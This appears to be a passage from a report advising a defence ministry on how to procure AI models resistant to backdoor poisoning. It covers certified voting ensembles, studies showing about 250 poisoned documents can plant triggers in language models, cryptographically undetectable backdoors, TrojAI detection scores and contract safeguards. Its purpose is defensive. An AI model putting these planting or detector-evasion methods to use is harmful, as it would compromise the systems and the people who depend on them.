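In October, Rose and Oprea (2026) published newer results in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, with partial funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They train each network on a random sample of the data and add noise to the sampled pictures. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned and each network is trained on 50 examples, about 60 per cent of the networks get no poisoned examples. The noise weakens the poison in the others, so the proof does not have to discount their votes entirely.

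The new method had a certified accuracy of over 45 per cent at telling handwritten ones from sevens when 2 per cent of the training set was poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5 per cent poisoning. The new result is an improvement but of little use to a buyer, because a model that always answered "one" would have a certified accuracy of about 50 per cent on this task.

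The proof also limits the trigger's ℓ2 length to 1 on handwritten digits, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, and to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A painted stripe would change the picture by far more than either limit. When Rose and Oprea let the attacker change each training picture by a length of 2 instead of 1, adding noise gave almost no advantage over sampling alone.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi needed about 0.3 minutes to train each of their digit networks. At that rate, training 10,000 networks would take about 50 hours on one processor, though training many in parallel shortens this.

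### How little poison is enough

Real attacks need very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

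The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who plants documents on public websites therefore does not need to plant more as models grow.

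Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that subtly distorts intelligence summaries might require more poisoned documents. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

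Partition voting could not realistically certify a language model against such an attack. Tolerating 250 added documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so the supplier would have to train and run at least 500 separate language models. In practice, such an ensemble might withstand far more poisoned documents than it was certified to tolerate. The certificate is calculated as if one poisoned document were enough to change a model's vote, whereas 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in the experiments.

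*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) proposes a narrower guarantee for AI agents. It certifies how many training examples an attacker would have to change to make an agent send another program a different valid command. As with the robot commands discussed earlier, the guarantee covers an action rather than open-ended text.

### When the supplier plants the backdoor

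All these certificates assume that the trainer followed the stated procedure. A buyer who receives 250 sets of weights can count the votes but cannot tell whether the supplier trained each network on a separate part of the data. A dishonest supplier could put the same backdoor into all 250, and a vote of 150 to 60 would then not rule out a backdoor. The independent proof checkers described earlier cannot confirm how the supplier trained a network, because they check only what the network does.

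Examining the weights may not reveal a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, describes two ways for a malicious trainer to hide one. The first uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer makes the model check each input for a hidden valid signature and change its answer when it finds one. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to discover the backdoor. The guarantee depends on the standard assumption that nobody can do so in a feasible amount of time. With this method, a tester who has the weights might still notice the added check.

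The other construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The trainer draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Checking the data and the training program can therefore be insufficient, because the trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular models of this type, not for all deep networks.

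An outsider who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender can learn to recognise it in the same way. The defender needs the model's weights, knowledge of the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could plant an easily learned secret trigger, but the defender could reconstruct it. The defender could not reconstruct a cryptographically protected trigger, but the attacker could not plant it through poisoning either.

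The result covers attacks that pass the secret to the model only through labels, so it does not cover a trainer who edits the weights. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. A ministry might collect some after an attack in the field, but it will not have them at the acceptance test.

### Detection results from TrojAI

Buyers who receive only a model's weights can still look for backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). The programme studied finished models because organisations often buy models without seeing the training data.

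Research teams submitted detection programs, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen. Two approaches stood out. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that consistently produces one particular output, which may reveal the trigger. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach.

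The table gives the best trigger-inversion result in six of the test rounds. The score, AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

| Type of model and date of the round | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 |
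| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector that scores 0.93 would be less useful in procurement than it sounds. It could catch 80 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 delivered models contained backdoors, it would flag 8 of them along with 99 clean models, and miss the other 2. Because most flagged models would be clean, a flag should lead to closer investigation, not automatic rejection.

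The perfect score for language models depended on strong backdoors, whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. An enemy could still use a less reliable trigger, since a painted stripe that hid only half of its trucks would be useful. In a question-answering round, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

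The programme tested no models with more than 7 billion parameters and did only limited work on advanced attacks. Detectors often failed on types of model their developers had not built them for. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that looked like backdoors and caused false alarms. A supplier who knows which detector the ministry uses could also adjust a backdoor until the detector misses it.

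Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. In one test on image classifiers, an SRI team's best method cut the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent. But Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently guarantee complete removal. If a test finds a backdoor, the buyer should demand a newly trained model instead of a repaired one.

### Evidence for different suppliers

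| What the supplier offers | Evidence the buyer can get | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | The government's laboratory trains the networks and calculates the certificate | Whether the data contain more poison than the certificate tolerates |
| Training under government supervision | A certificate from a run that inspectors have watched | The same, and whether the inspectors missed any tampering |
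| Finished weights only | Backdoor detection and red-team searches for triggers | Backdoors that current detectors miss |

Access to the training data gives the strongest evidence. The laboratory can repeat the training with its own random numbers, which also blocks the tampering that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. For a set the size of CIFAR-10, training all 250 networks takes less than two and a half hours of processor time. For larger networks, the laboratory could retrain a random selection and compare the weights, if it uses the same software and hardware. A supplier would have to tamper with at least 46 of the 250 networks to overturn a vote of 150 to 60 on a picture, and retraining 20 at random would catch at least one of them more than 98 per cent of the time. A supplier could overturn a narrower vote by tampering with fewer networks, which the check would be less likely to catch.

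If the laboratory has the training data, it can also search it for poisoned examples. *RPP* (2026) offers a certified method for detecting them. The method assumes that the attacker supplied bad data but had no control over training, so it suits cases where an honest contractor bought pictures from an unknown source.

If a contractor will not hand over its data, inspectors can supervise the training on its premises. They can record a digital fingerprint of the dataset, supply the random numbers, watch the run and take the weights away when it ends. The data may still contain poison, but the inspectors can confirm that the contractor trained each network on the part of the data assigned to it, so the certified guarantee holds.

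Many commercial language models come as weights alone or as an online service, and no certificate against poisoning is available for them. A ministry can run detection tests if it has the weights, but if it has only the online service, it cannot use trigger inversion methods that need the weights.

The solicitation has to require data access, because a contractor who did not keep the exact dataset, its division into parts and the random seeds cannot reconstruct them at delivery. The contract should also require the contractor to keep these records for as long as the drone is in service and to provide new ones after each retraining, since every new batch of data is another opportunity for poisoning.
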